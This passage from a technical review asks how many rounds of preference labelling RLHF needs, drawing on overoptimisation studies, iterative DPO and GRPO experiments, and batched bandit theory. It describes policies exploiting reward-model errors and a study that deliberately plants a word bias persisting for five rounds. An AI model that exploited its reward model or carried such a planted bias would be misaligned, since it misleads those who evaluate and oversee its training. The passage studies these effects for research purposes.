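How much weaker is unclear. Gao and colleagues' reward models were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. By that standard, if 10,000 labels were split into sixteen separate batches of 625, a reward model trained on just one batch would barely beat chance.

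Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found a much gentler relationship. They used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, and the achievable improvement grew roughly as

√min(ln N, K)

where N is the number of comparisons and K the allowed KL divergence. When labels are the limit, cutting N from 10,000 to 2,500 costs about 8% of the improvement, and cutting it to 625 costs about 16%.

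These results are hard to reconcile for small batches. Gao and colleagues mention that some of OpenAI's internal findings disagreed with their threshold of 2,000, so it may be specific to their setup. Aouad and colleagues used newer reward models, and their theory assumes that the team picks comparisons without knowing how good the answers are, as in a single round. Training on all the labels collected so far avoids most of the danger of small batches, although the newest answers then make up a smaller share of the data each round.

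The formula for M rounds was also only a prediction. Gao and colleagues never ran a second round and listed the multi-round case as future work.

### Fresh answers and fresh labels

Other research compares offline training, such as plain DPO, with online training, which samples new answers from the policy as it learns. Online training usually performs better. This result, often cited in support of collecting preferences in several rounds, is weaker evidence than it looks because in most of these experiments humans, or the gold model used in their place, provide labels only once. A reward model trained on those labels then labels the new answers.

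Tang and colleagues' study is the best known. They had a gold model relabel four public datasets, then trained one policy directly on those labels and another online, using a preference model fitted to the same labels. At the same KL divergence, the online policy generally won more comparisons, and its peak was higher on all four datasets. They then tested five explanations for the gap:

- **Coverage.** They saved everything the online run had generated, shuffled it, and trained offline on that. This helped little, except on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models.
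- **Answer quality.** They trained offline on answers from the finished online policy. The results were poor, even though the answers themselves were much better.
- **Accuracy as a judge.** The preference model was better than the offline policy at predicting which answer would win. But among offline policies, the better judges did not write better answers.
- **The loss function.** They switched to simply imitating the winning answer. The gap remained, again except on the Chatbot Arena data, although the shuffled online data now worked about as well as online training.
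- **Model size.** Policies of up to 11 billion parameters narrowed the gap but did not close it.

Having at least one answer in each pair come from the starting policy did seem to help. Tang and colleagues concluded that sampling from the current policy matters in itself. However, the match didn't have to be exact, since they could shuffle the online data to some extent before performance dropped. This is mildly encouraging for anyone working in rounds, where the labelled answers are always slightly out of date.

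Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) questioned this explanation in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. A model trained on the old comparisons labels the policy's new samples, so these samples add no information about what people want, and it is unclear why they should help. The team trained summarisation models online and offline from the same checkpoint, with the same labels and optimiser, and still found a gap of 10 to 12 percentage points in win rate. Nearly tripling the number of prompts in the online run made almost no difference.

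Their preferred explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A reward model can learn the simple rule for judging from limited data, and online training then searches for a policy that satisfies it. If that is right, the advantage of online training should vanish when judging is as hard as writing. When they tested this with two-word summaries, the advantage shrank to about one point. It disappeared when they scored summaries by their word overlap with a reference summary that the model couldn't see.

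A labelling team can get a lot of the online advantage from one round of labels, as long as it trains a reward model on them. Song and colleagues improved on DPO with even less, by adding unlabelled samples to control the KL divergence. But the team can't find out that the reward model is wrong about the new answers unless someone labels them.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, came closer to testing a real second round. They trained three models twice with DPO, using either the model's own current answers or answers written by other models. PairRM, a small preference model standing in for human raters, gave both kinds of answers new labels. The figures below are length-adjusted win rates against a reference model on AlpacaEval 2.0.

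| Model | Start | After one iteration: others' answers | After one iteration: own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% |
| Zephyr 7B | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% |
| Phi-2 2.7B | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% |

Llama-3 kept benefiting from training on its own answers. After a first iteration on them, it reached 44.5% with a second, but only 36.4% when it switched to other models' answers. Zephyr did better with other models' answers at first, but after that it reached 33.3% by training on its own answers, compared with 23.8% by continuing with other models' answers. Phi-2 got worse when it trained on its own answers from the start.

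Sun and colleagues suggest that a weak model first needs varied examples, and that its own answers become useful once they are good enough. In terms of coverage, labeling a model's own answers can't teach it to write good ones if none of them are good. For such a model, a first round on answers from several stronger models may be a better use of money than an extra round on its own answers.

### When one round may be enough

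A small change in behaviour may not need a second round. In Gao and colleagues' formula, the gain from extra rounds is proportional to D, so extra rounds help less when the policy stays close to its starting point. Stopping early also loses fairly little quality, since the formula still gives 85% of the peak at half the best single-round distance. Ziegler and colleagues' style tasks may be an example of such a small change, since continuous collection was no better than a single batch at making stories cheerful or descriptive.

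One round can also be enough if the first batch contains the kinds of answers the final model should give. Chatbot Arena's answers come from many different models, which may be why Tang and colleagues' offline methods came closer to online ones there. A team can aim for similar variety by sampling from several models or by using prompts that draw out rare but valuable answers.

More cautious optimisation can also prevent some of the damage. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same labels, a quarter of them deliberately flipped. They then rewarded the policy according to the lowest of the five scores, or subtracted a penalty where the scores differed. With a small KL penalty, either method prevented overoptimisation without noticeably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a KL penalty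 20 times as large, which limited how much the policy improved. But five models trained on the same data will share some errors, and cautious optimisation keeps a policy away from unfamiliar answers, including good ones.

Some rewards also stay accurate longer than others. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), an AI judge scored a small model's answers through 100 steps of reinforcement learning. The judge's average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy, even though it had not been calibrated on any of that model's answers. These tasks had an answer key, and 100 steps is a short run. Human preferences about tone or helpfulness are harder to define, so a team has less reason to expect its first reward model for them to stay accurate.

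## What do experiments show as rounds are added?

Experiments that track quality over several rounds nearly always use a large model instead of human raters, mainly because of cost. In one of the most careful, Wolf and colleagues scored answers to 2,000 instructions at about 20 checkpoints per round. Four rounds and eight repetitions required about 1.3 million scores for a single version of the training procedure, which would have cost about $1.3 million if humans had provided them at $1 each.

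Experiments with simulated raters can show how training responds to fresh answers, but they leave out some practical problems of real rounds. A simulated rater applies the same standard in every round, whereas real teams change their raters and instructions along the way.

### Four rounds with a simulated rater

Wolf and colleagues used a very small policy, the 410-million-parameter version of the Pythia language model. A "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for people. In each round, the current policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model labelled the pairs. The team trained a 70-million-parameter reward model on the labels and optimised the policy against it for 6,000 steps of PPO.

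After a single round, the average gold score fell below zero once the policy had moved past a KL divergence of about 200. By the fourth round, the main versions of the procedure kept positive scores at those distances. The small reward model also came closer to the gold model with each round. For most versions, though, the gains had shrunk after three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

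Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of scores from the two reward models, including the extremes. In every round, the distributions diverged again late in training, when the policy had gone well beyond the labelled answers. A team that checks only average scores could miss this part of the remaining problem.

These results do not establish three rounds as a general limit. Each round added 1,000 labels, so in the version that pooled all labels, the second round doubled the reward model's data, the third increased it by half, and the fourth by a third. With these shrinking proportional increases, gains would probably have diminished even if fresh answers had no effect. The logarithm in Gao and colleagues' formula also makes the fourth round worth less than half as much as the second.

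The training setup may also exaggerate the value of extra rounds. The KL penalty was tiny (β = 0.0001), so the policy could drift a long way, and the first round went badly wrong. If a team restrains its policy more or stops training earlier, later rounds have less to correct.

### Fresh answers or more labels?

By the fourth round, Wolf and colleagues had both newer answers and more labels than in the first. They tried three ways of choosing the reward model's training data, which helps separate the effect of newer answers from the effect of more labels.

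| Data for the fourth reward model | Labels | Seeds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest round only | 1,000 | 4 | Much better than round one |
| Equal sample from all four rounds | 1,000 | 8 | Slightly better than latest only |
| All labels so far | 4,000 | 8 | Best |

In the latest-only version, the fourth reward model trained on the same number of labels as the first, yet the policy still did much better, so a larger training set can't explain the improvement. The main difference was that the answers came from a policy that had already been through three rounds. This version's result is the least certain of the three because limited computing power allowed only four repetitions. But the version with equal samples also limited the reward model to 1,000 labels, and it did at least as well across all eight repetitions.

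Pooling all the labels improved the results further, mostly at KL divergences between 50 and 200, and the advantage was already visible in the second round. So fresh answers and extra labels both seem to help, but the paper presents these results as curves, without scores that would show how much each contributed.

Pooling labels that a team already has only makes reward-model training longer. Wolf and colleagues also tried keeping the old reward models instead, by averaging their scores, averaging their weights, or using the lowest score. With 70-million-parameter reward models, averaging scores or weights was no better than using the latest model alone. With 160 million parameters, averaging the scores or taking the lowest worked almost as well as pooling the labels by the fourth round.

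No version spent all 4,000 labels in one round, which would be the most useful comparison for a team with a fixed budget. Even the latest-only version used 4,000 labels in total, since the earlier labels shaped the policies that wrote the later answers. A single round of 4,000 might have done fairly well. If Gao and colleagues' minimum of about 2,000 comparisons for a useful reward model applies here, the first round was unusually weak, which would make the later rounds look better than they are.

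### Carrying the policy over

In all of these versions the policy restarted from the supervised model at the beginning of each round. Wolf and colleagues also tried continuing from the previous round's policy, which keeps the earlier training, but this worked badly. The policy overoptimised in each of the first two rounds, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. The team attributes this partly to the policy giving similar answers after so much training, which left it few alternatives to learn from.

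A compromise, starting each round from a weighted average of the previous round's initial and final weights, worked better. Average quality improved steadily, but the worst runs still didn't recover, and the method never quite matched restarting.

The same overoptimised policies still produced useful training data. In the versions that restarted, each new reward model was trained on answers from the previous round's policy, including the flawed ones. A team can therefore label a bad model's answers to correct its reward model, then discard the bad model.

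Restarting is not always necessary. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Workflow*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with three iterations of DPO, continuing from the latest policy each time. This halved the training time, and they saw no loss in performance compared with restarting. One likely reason is that their KL penalty always measured distance from the original supervised model. In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, the penalty measured distance from the model at the start of the current round, so the policy could drift further with every round.

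### Updating every 64 labels

Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested much more frequent updates in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026). They fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma, Google's open model, with up to 200,000 labels. The labels came from a simulated rater, a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. The rater converted its scores for two answers into a probability and used that to draw the label at random, so the labels were noisy, as human labels are.

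| Method | Labels between updates | Updates over 200,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| One round | 200,000 | 1 |
| Periodic | 25,600 | 7 or 8 |
| Online | 64 | About 3,100 |
| Online with directed exploration | 64 | About 3,100 |

The last method also chose which answers to compare. For each prompt, the policy wrote 16 answers, and 100 small networks attached to the reward model predicted the rater's choice for every pair. The rater then judged the pair on which those predictions varied most. For a question about whether a comment was positive or negative, the method paired "positive" with "neutral" rather than pairing two answers that both meant "positive".

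With fewer than 20,000 labels and about 300 model updates, this method matched the one-round method with 200,000 labels. This result doesn't help much with choosing between, for example, three rounds and eight, because at 20,000 labels the periodic method hadn't finished its first round and was still identical to the one-round method.

Asghari and colleagues write that the periodic method and both online methods did much better than one round. They show the periodic method's results only as a curve, without exact win rates. They also say that shorter periods help more, but they tested only one period, 25,600 labels.

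The methods differed in more than how often they updated. The one-round and periodic methods trained the policy on random pairs of its answers, while the online methods also used the answers the reward model scored highest and lowest out of 16. The online methods also added a small positive constant to every training signal. Without it, online training improved for a while and then collapsed. The team tuned each method separately by trial and error, so some of the gap may come from better tuning.

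Directed exploration may not require an update every 64 labels. A team could use the same kind of disagreement to choose pairs for a round of 10,000, although the choices would become less informative as the round went on. Asghari and colleagues didn't test directed exploration with less frequent updates, so it's unclear how much of the tenfold saving would remain with only a few rounds.

Few human labelling teams could work at this pace. To match it, Liu and colleagues' annotators, for example, would have needed a new model about every working hour.

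The paper also predicts a thousandfold saving at one million labels, which is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted each method's win rate after n labels with the curve

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b)

where a is the number of labels at which the method wins half its comparisons, and b sets how quickly it improves after that. Two methods, 1 and 2, have equal win rates when (n₁/a₁)^b₁ = (n₂/a₂)^b₂, so the ratio of labels they need, n₂/n₁, grows in proportion to

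n₁^(b₁/b₂ − 1)

The saving can rise from 10-fold at 20,000 labels to 1,000-fold at a million only if b is about 2.2 times as large for directed exploration as for one round. If the true ratio were 1.8, the saving at a million labels would be about 230-fold. The prediction also assumes the one-round curve still holds at a billion labels, 5,000 times as many as the experiment used.

### A bias that lasted until the fifth round

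A model can score well and still have a fault that a later round would reduce. In an extreme example, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer prompts containing "can you" in one of two ways. The good answers kept mentioning "AI", whether or not it was relevant, and the bad ones did not.

GPT-4.1 then ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, and the team paired the best with the worst. In 41% of the pairs, only the preferred answer mentioned AI, while the reverse happened in 0.1%. When two answers had similar content, GPT-4.1 chose the one without the word "AI" 79% of the time. But a preference label doesn't record why an answer won, so the reward model learned to reward both quality and the word "AI". After one round of PPO, nearly every answer contained the word. Human judgements would probably have had the same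 effect, since labels from 20 crowdworkers on 1,000 of the prompts showed much the same pattern.

Hahm and colleagues then tested whether more rounds would fix this. In each new round, they took the best model from the previous round, had GPT-4.1 rank its answers to 2,560 new prompts, and added the rankings to the old data. They trained a new reward model on all the data and restarted the policy from the original biased model. In rounds two and three, the bias grew about as fast as in round one. It grew more slowly in round four, and training largely suppressed it only in round five. Answer quality also improved more slowly in round five.

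The bias faded because a shrinking share of the data favoured it. The best models from earlier rounds mentioned AI in almost every answer, so in most new pairs both answers mentioned it, and the label gave no information about whether the word was preferred. If none of the new pairs had favoured the bias, the share of all pairs favouring it would have fallen from 41% in round one to 27% in round two and 14% in round five.

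A team shouldn't rely on this kind of dilution, because in a separate test Hahm and colleagues found that the bias grew even when only 5% of the pairs favoured it. They had the policy write several answers and kept the one with the highest score, rather than retraining the policy. Comparing the model's answers with good answers from a different model would probably work faster, because the judge could choose a good answer without the word.

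Wolf and colleagues' gains had mostly levelled off after three rounds. A team that stopped at that point in this experiment would have released a model with the bias at nearly full strength. The team could not have detected the bias from the win rate, because both rose together. To decide when to stop, a team needs to check for specific unwanted behaviours as well as measure overall quality.

The number of rounds needed, five here, depends on how many new labels each round added to the old ones, so a team that relied less on its first batch might have suppressed the bias sooner. The researchers also planted the bias deliberately, and the answers without the word told users to do harmful things. They leave open whether ordinary training produces anything similar. But even when they made the biased answers only slightly better, selecting the best of 16 answers tripled the bias, from 11% to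 33%.

### New answers, same judge

Experiments that refresh the answers without new human labels test only part of what a round of human preference collection does, but they cost much less and include finer comparisons.

Dong and colleagues ran three iterations with 20,000 prompts each, and a fixed reward model ranked the answers. The length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 10.2% for the supervised model to 31.3% after the three iterations, compared with 22.5% after ordinary DPO.

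Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, varied how often the policy wrote new answers. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 prompts from real users for up to 1,500 steps of DPO, again with a fixed reward model as the judge. The win rates are from AlpacaEval 2.0, where the model scored 27.3% before this training.

| Steps between refreshes | Sets of answers in 1,500 steps | Win rate |
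|---|---|---|
| No refresh | 1 | 53.2% |
| 10 | 150 | 81.6% |
| 5 | 300 | 78.7% |
| 1 | 1,500 | 83.1% |

Refreshing the answers every ten steps worked about as well as refreshing them at every step, with a difference of 1.5 percentage points that is within the margin of error. With 100 steps between refreshes, training on these prompts was too unstable to use. On mathematics problems, where a program checked the answers, refreshing every 100 steps gave 58.9% accuracy on the Math500 benchmark, compared with 58.7% for refreshing at every step and 53.7% for never refreshing.

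GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that draws several answers to each prompt and makes the better ones more likely. It normally draws new answers every few updates. In *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, Tian, Xie and Wei (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics for 4,096 updates, split into between one and eight stages, and drew new answers only at the start of each stage.

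| Sets of answers | Updates per set | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 (standard GRPO) | 4 | 47.3% |
| 8 | 512 | 47.3% |
| 4 | 1,024 | 48.0% |
| 2 | 2,048 | 46.1% |
| 1 | 4,096 | 45.7% |

Four sets of answers did as well as 1,024, though differences of a point or two could easily be noise because some of the benchmarks have only a few dozen problems. Across five models, training in four stages matched or slightly beat standard GRPO on four models and scored about two points lower on the fifth. It was also about 1.5 times as fast on average.

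To make this work, Tian and colleagues had to change the algorithm. Standard GRPO limits updates on words whose probability has moved by more than about 20% since the policy wrote the answer. With old answers, this limit discards much of the useful signal, and accuracy with four stages was only 41.8%. Loosening the limit helped at first, but then training collapsed. They fixed this by also ignoring any below-average answer once the policy had made part of it extremely unlikely. A team that reduces the number of refreshes in an existing pipeline without changing the algorithm may get much worse results than those in the table.

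### What this means for human rounds

Answers from a model that is hundreds of updates old can still be useful for training, so raters don't need to see the latest model. If retraining runs late and raters spend a week labeling the previous version's answers, those labels are probably still worth having.

But the results don't show that four rounds of human labels are enough. The answer checker in Tian and colleagues' experiment was as accurate at the end of training as at the start, whereas a reward model trained on human preferences becomes less accurate. Refreshing more often can make things worse by helping the policy find the reward model's mistakes sooner. In Lanchantin and colleagues' experiment, answers to the user prompts generally grew longer during training because the reward model gave longer answers higher scores, so the team had to allow for length when choosing a checkpoint.

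*Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared a fixed reward model with an updated one. With the fixed reward model, Llama 3 8B's score on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 23.1% to 33.6%, 43.4% and then 47.2% over three iterations of DPO, so the third iteration added much less than either of the first two. Ordinary DPO without iterations reached 44.3%, only about three points below the score after three iterations.

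In their own method, Shi and colleagues updated the reward model after the first iteration. They had no new human labels, so they assumed that the new policy's answers were usually better than the old policy's, filtered out doubtful pairs, and trained the reward model on the rest. The win rate rose from 38.4% after the first iteration to 54.1% after the second.

Part of that advantage didn't come from updating the reward model, since the method was already about five points ahead of ordinary iterative DPO after one iteration, before any update. The second iteration, which is a fairer comparison, added 15.7 points with the updated reward model and 9.8 with the fixed one. This suggests that an out-of-date reward model was limiting the policy's improvement. But updating the reward model this way is a risky substitute for collecting human labels. If the new policy has learned to exploit a flaw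 in the reward model, training on the assumption that the policy's answers are better will reinforce the flaw.

In practice, a team can schedule answer generation separately from human preference collection. It can generate new answers as often as its computers allow, since that needs no raters, and collect preferences only when the reward model needs correcting.

### When the first round misleads

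First-round results can also be a poor guide to the value of a second round. Sun and colleagues found that Zephyr reached a win rate of 33.3% when trained first on other models' answers and then on its own, but only about 22% in the opposite order.

Sun and colleagues propose a test for when a model is ready to learn from its own answers. It compares those answers with the existing ones to see which are closer to what the judge prefers. Each sequence used a simulated judge and only two iterations, so it's uncertain how well the pattern carries over to human raters and longer projects.

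Still, a team that had started with Zephyr's own answers would have seen a gain of less than six points and might have concluded that another round wasn't worth paying for. Training on Zephyr's own answers added more than twelve points when it followed a first iteration on other models' answers.

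## How few batches does a bandit learner need?

Bandit theorists have proved answers to a simpler version of the question about rounds. In their version, a learner makes a fixed number of choices but sees the results only at the end of each batch. According to the best-known result, a learner making a million choices needs four or five batches to do nearly as well as one that sees every result immediately. That number depends on how one measures success, and the setting is much simpler than a language model, which has far too many possible answers to try one by one.

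### The batched bandit

The name "multi-armed bandit" comes from slot machines, once known as one-armed bandits. The learner has K options, called arms, and makes T choices, called pulls. Each pull returns a noisy reward from the chosen arm. If the best arm has an average reward of 0.6 and another has an average of 0.5, each pull of the other arm adds 0.1 to the learner's cumulative regret.

Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues studied the batched version in *Batched Bandit Problems* (2016) because of clinical trials. Outcomes can take months or years to appear, so doctors treat patients in groups instead of waiting for each result before treating the next person. A pilot study, a full trial and general use of the winning treatment make three batches. In the formal version, the learner commits to a plan for each batch before that batch starts. With one batch, it gets no results in time to use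 them, and with T batches, it can react to every reward, as in the classical problem.

The rewards from the last batch also arrive too late to influence any choice, so the learner should pull whichever arm looks best throughout that batch. For a labelling team, the last batch is more like releasing the model than collecting more labels, so four batches correspond to three rounds of learning and a release.

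### Eliminating arms

Perchet and colleagues worked with two arms. Gao, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem*, extended the results to any number with a method called batched successive elimination:

1. Every arm starts as a candidate.
2. In each batch except the last, the learner pulls all remaining candidates equally often.
3. At the end of the batch, it averages each candidate's rewards so far. It drops any candidate whose average is below the best one by at least √(γ ln(TK)/τ), where τ is the number of pulls each candidate has had and γ is a constant.
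4. In the last batch, it pulls only the candidate with the highest average.

The threshold in step 3 shrinks as evidence accumulates, so the learner drops bad arms early and close rivals late. The proof requires γ to be at least 12, which makes the learner extremely unlikely to drop the best arm. With γ at 12, 50,000 pulls and three arms, the threshold falls to 0.1 only after about 14,300 pulls of each arm, which together make up 86% of the total. Gao, Han and colleagues set γ to 1 in their experiments, which reduces this to about 1,200 pulls per arm.

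### When should each batch end?

When the batches end matters more than how many there are. Suppose there are two arms, their average rewards differ by at most 1, and the noise in each reward is also about 1. After t pulls the learner knows the averages to within roughly 1/√t, so it can't reliably detect a gap smaller than that.

With two batches, the learner explores until some time t₁ and then commits. Exploring costs up to about t₁, if the gap turns out to be large. Committing can cost about T/√t₁, because the learner may choose the wrong arm when the gap is near 1/√t₁ and then stay with it for the remaining pulls. A longer first batch raises the first cost and lowers the second, and the worst case is smallest when they are equal:

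t₁ = T/√t₁, so t₁ = T^(2/3)

For a million pulls, the first batch has t₁ = 10,000 pulls, or 1% of the total. After it, the learner can still miss a gap of 0.01 between arms, and using an arm that is 0.01 worse for the remaining 990,000 pulls loses about 9,900 in reward. If the first batch had only 1,000 pulls, the learner could miss a gap of 0.03 and lose over 30,000. If it had 100,000 pulls, exploration alone could lose around 100,000.

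The same balancing works for any number of batches. In batch m, the learner may still be pulling an arm that the first t_(m−1) pulls couldn't rule out, at a cost of about t_m/√t_(m−1). Setting all these costs equal to a common value a gives

t₁ = a, t_m = a√t_(m−1)

and therefore t_m = a^(2 − 2^(1−m)). Since the last batch has to end at T, the worst-case regret is

a = T^(1/(2 − 2^(1−M)))

This table applies the formula to a million pulls, ignoring constants and logarithms.

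| Batches | Pulls completed at the end of each batch | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 10,000, then 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 2,700, 139,000, then 1,000,000 | 2,700 |
| 4 | 1,600, 63,000, 398,000, then 1,000,000 | 1,600 |
| 5 | 1,250, 44,000, 263,000, 640,000, then 1,000,000 | 1,250 |
| No limit | — | 1,000 |

Over T = 1 million pulls, even a learner that sees each reward immediately has a regret of about √T, or 1,000, because that many pulls can't reveal a gap of 0.001 between the arms' average rewards. Going from one batch to two removes 99% of the regret, while going from four to five removes only 350 of the remaining 1,600.

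To see where log log T comes from, divide the worst-case regret by √T. The ratio is

T^(1/(2(2^M − 1)))

so each extra batch roughly halves the exponent. Once 2^M is about as large as ln T, the ratio is below 2, and further batches can barely help. That happens at M = log₂(ln T), which is 3.8 for a million pulls and 4.8 for a trillion. The number of arms doesn't affect the schedule much. In Gao, Han and colleagues' result it multiplies the regret by about √K, with or without batches.

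No method can do much better with the same number of batches, because both papers prove lower bounds that match the formula up to constants and logarithmic factors. But those constants are large, with a factor of 16 in Perchet and colleagues' proof, so the table is more useful for comparing schedules than for predicting actual losses.

### Equal batches do badly

Clinical trials often use batches of equal size. With five equal batches and a million pulls, the learner can't react until pull 200,000. If one arm is worse by 1 per pull, the learner has lost about 100,000 by then, compared with a worst case of around 1,250 on the balanced schedule. A learner would need about a thousand equal batches to get the worst case down to 1,000.

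Simulations support this ordering. Gao, Han and colleagues simulated three arms with average rewards of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5 over 50,000 pulls. The balanced schedule usually had the lowest regret, and with four batches its regret was close to that of a standard method that updates after every reward.

Perchet and colleagues compared five batches with UCB2, a bandit algorithm that updates much more often, on two arms with a gap of 0.1. UCB2 generally lost less. But with normally distributed rewards and between 10,000 and 40,000 pulls, the five balanced batches did better than UCB2, which used around 50. They illustrate the practical effect with a trial that measured sexually transmitted infections six months after an intervention. The trial would take a year and a half with the balanced schedule and up to 28 years with UCB2's 56 batches.

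### Easy problems need more batches

The balanced schedule limits the learner's loss in the worst case, but it wastes pulls when one arm is much better than the other. If the gap is 0.5, a learner that updates after every reward needs roughly ln T/0.25, or about 55 pulls, to identify the better arm with confidence. On the four-batch schedule, the learner explores for 1,600 pulls regardless of the gap and loses about 400 in reward. That is well below the worst-case loss of 1,600, but many times more than necessary.

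A stricter guarantee requires the learner to do well relative to the difficulty of the problem it actually faces. Without batches, the best achievable regret is about

ln T × Σ 1/Δ_i

where Δ_i is the gap between arm i and the best arm, and the sum runs over all the worse arms. To come close to this, a batch has to end soon after the learner has enough evidence, whatever the gap. Since the learner doesn't know the gap, the batch ends should grow by a constant factor. With six batches and a million pulls, they fall at 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000. If the learner has enough evidence after 150 pulls, it carries on until pull 1,000, and in general it overshoots by up to ten times.

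For M batches the factor is T^(1/M), and regret rises by about the same factor. At a million pulls, the factor is 1,000 with two batches, 32 with four, 4 with ten, and 2.7 with fourteen. The learner therefore needs about log T batches to keep the rise in regret to a constant factor. Gao, Han and colleagues proved that it needs at least about log T/log log T. Ignoring constants, that is 14 and 5 batches respectively for a million pulls, so this guarantee takes noticeably more batches than the worst-case one.

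*Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (Esfandiari, Karbasi and colleagues, 2020) improved the upper bound with a method that adjusts the size of each batch to the number of surviving arms. In the earlier bound, every arm counted as if it were as hard to rule out as the closest rival. Suppose there are 100 arms, with one worse than the best by 0.01 and the other 98 worse by 1. The new bound uses the sum of 1/Δ_i, which is 198, while the earlier bound used 100/0.01, or 10,000.

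### Letting the data choose when a batch ends

A learner could also decide when to end each batch after seeing the previous results, but in the worst case this helps little. With two batches it doesn't help, because the learner has to fix the end of the first batch before it has any data, and the second ends at T. For larger M, Gao, Han and colleagues showed that choosing the ends from the data can lower the bounds by at most a factor of about M², though they don't know whether a reduction that large is possible.

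According to *Batched Kernelized Bandits* (2026), batches that adapt to the data also have essentially the same worst-case behaviour as fixed ones when there is a continuous range of options whose quality varies smoothly. *Batched Thompson Sampling* (2021) used the data to decide when each batch ended and achieved both guarantees with about log T batches, although the worst-case guarantee holds only up to a logarithmic factor. But Perchet and colleagues' fixed schedule, with batch ends that grow by a constant factor, also achieves both with about that many. The data can be more useful for timing updates in linear models, where each result gives information about many options.

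All of these results assume that each arm's average reward stays the same. If rewards can change arbitrarily over time, Esfandiari and colleagues proved that regret with M batches is at least about T/M, however the learner chooses them. Matching a learner without batches then takes at least about √(T/K) batches, or roughly 700 for a million pulls and two arms. Human preferences don't change in the worst possible way, as this model allows. But a team that rewrites its labelling guidelines between rounds weakens the assumption under which four or five batches are enough.

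### Learning from comparisons

Preference labels match the dueling bandit problem, where the learner picks two arms at each step and sees only which one wins. *Batched Dueling Bandits* (Agarwal, Ghuge and Nagarajan, 2022) was the first paper to study this problem with batches.

The best arm needs a new definition because comparisons can go in circles, with A usually beating B, B beating C, and C beating A. The standard choice is the Condorcet winner, an arm that wins at least half of its comparisons against every other arm. A circle like this one has no Condorcet winner. When one exists, the regret of a comparison is again an average over the two arms compared, this time of how far the winner's win rate against each exceeds 50%. If the winner beats one of them 60% of the time and the other 70%, comparing those two adds (0.1 + 0.2)/2, or 0.15, to the regret.

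Their simplest method resembles successive elimination. In each batch the learner compares every pair of surviving arms equally often, and it drops any arm that has clearly lost to another. The number of comparisons per pair grows by a factor of T^(1/M) from one batch to the next, and regret is at most about

K × T^(1/M) × ln T × Σ 1/Δ_i

where Δ_i is now arm i's losing margin against the winner. So about log T batches are enough again. The extra factor of K comes from comparing all pairs, of which 100 arms have 4,950.

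The learner can avoid most of those comparisons if preferences follow a consistent ranking and the margins between arms meet two conditions. If A ranks above B and B above C, A's margin over C must be at least as large as the larger of A's margin over B and B's margin over C, and no larger than their sum. The Bradley-Terry formula satisfies both conditions. Under these conditions, the learner can draw a random sample of about √K of the K arms and compare the rest only with those. For 100 arms, that takes about 1,000 pairs instead of 4,950.

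The same team's follow-up, *An Asymptotically Optimal Batched Algorithm for the Dueling Bandit Problem* (2022), assumes only that a Condorcet winner exists. In each batch, the learner finds the arm that has convincingly beaten the most others. It then compares those beaten arms only with this leader, and the rest with every surviving arm. This makes the part of the regret that grows with T proportional to K instead of K². On several real datasets, the method did almost as well with about log T batches as methods that update after every comparison. In theory, no method with fewer than about log T/log log T batches can match those methods, even when preferences follow a consistent ranking.

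### Finding the best arm

The bandit problem closest to final-policy error is best-arm identification, in which only the learner's final choice matters. The learner tries to pick the best arm with a small chance of error, δ, using few pulls and few rounds.

Agarwal, Agarwal and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Limited Rounds of Adaptivity*, found that very few rounds are enough if the learner knows the gap Δ between the best arm and the next. With n arms and r rounds, it needs about

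(n/Δ²) × (log^(r) n + log(1/δ))

pulls, where log^(r) means taking the logarithm r times and stopping if the result falls to 1. The table shows the part in brackets for a 5% chance of error, using logarithms to base 2 and ignoring constants.

| Rounds | 10 arms | 1,000 arms | 1,000,000 arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.6 | 14.3 | 24.3 |
| 2 | 6.1 | 7.6 | 8.6 |
| 3 | 5.3 | 6.1 | 6.4 |
| 4 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 5.4 |

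A second round reduces the number of pulls by nearly two thirds with a million arms, about half with a thousand, and only a fifth with ten. With few arms, a single round is nearly as good as several.

Agarwal, Agarwal and colleagues reduce the number of rounds by eliminating arms faster and faster. A common older method drops half the arms each round, so it takes 16 rounds to get from 65,536 arms to one. Their algorithm keeps a much smaller share after each round. With fewer arms left, it can pull each one more times, which improves its estimates and lets it eliminate an even larger share in the next round. It needs about log\* n rounds for n arms, where log\* n is the number of times you must take the logarithm of n before the result is 1 or less. This is 4 for 65,536 arms and stays at 5 or below until n has nearly 20,000 digits. They therefore conclude that five rounds are enough for any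 realistic problem, and they prove that essentially log\* n rounds are necessary unless the learner makes extra pulls.

The same results apply to picking the best items from pairwise comparisons, where the learner compares each item with randomly chosen others and treats the item's share of wins as its reward.

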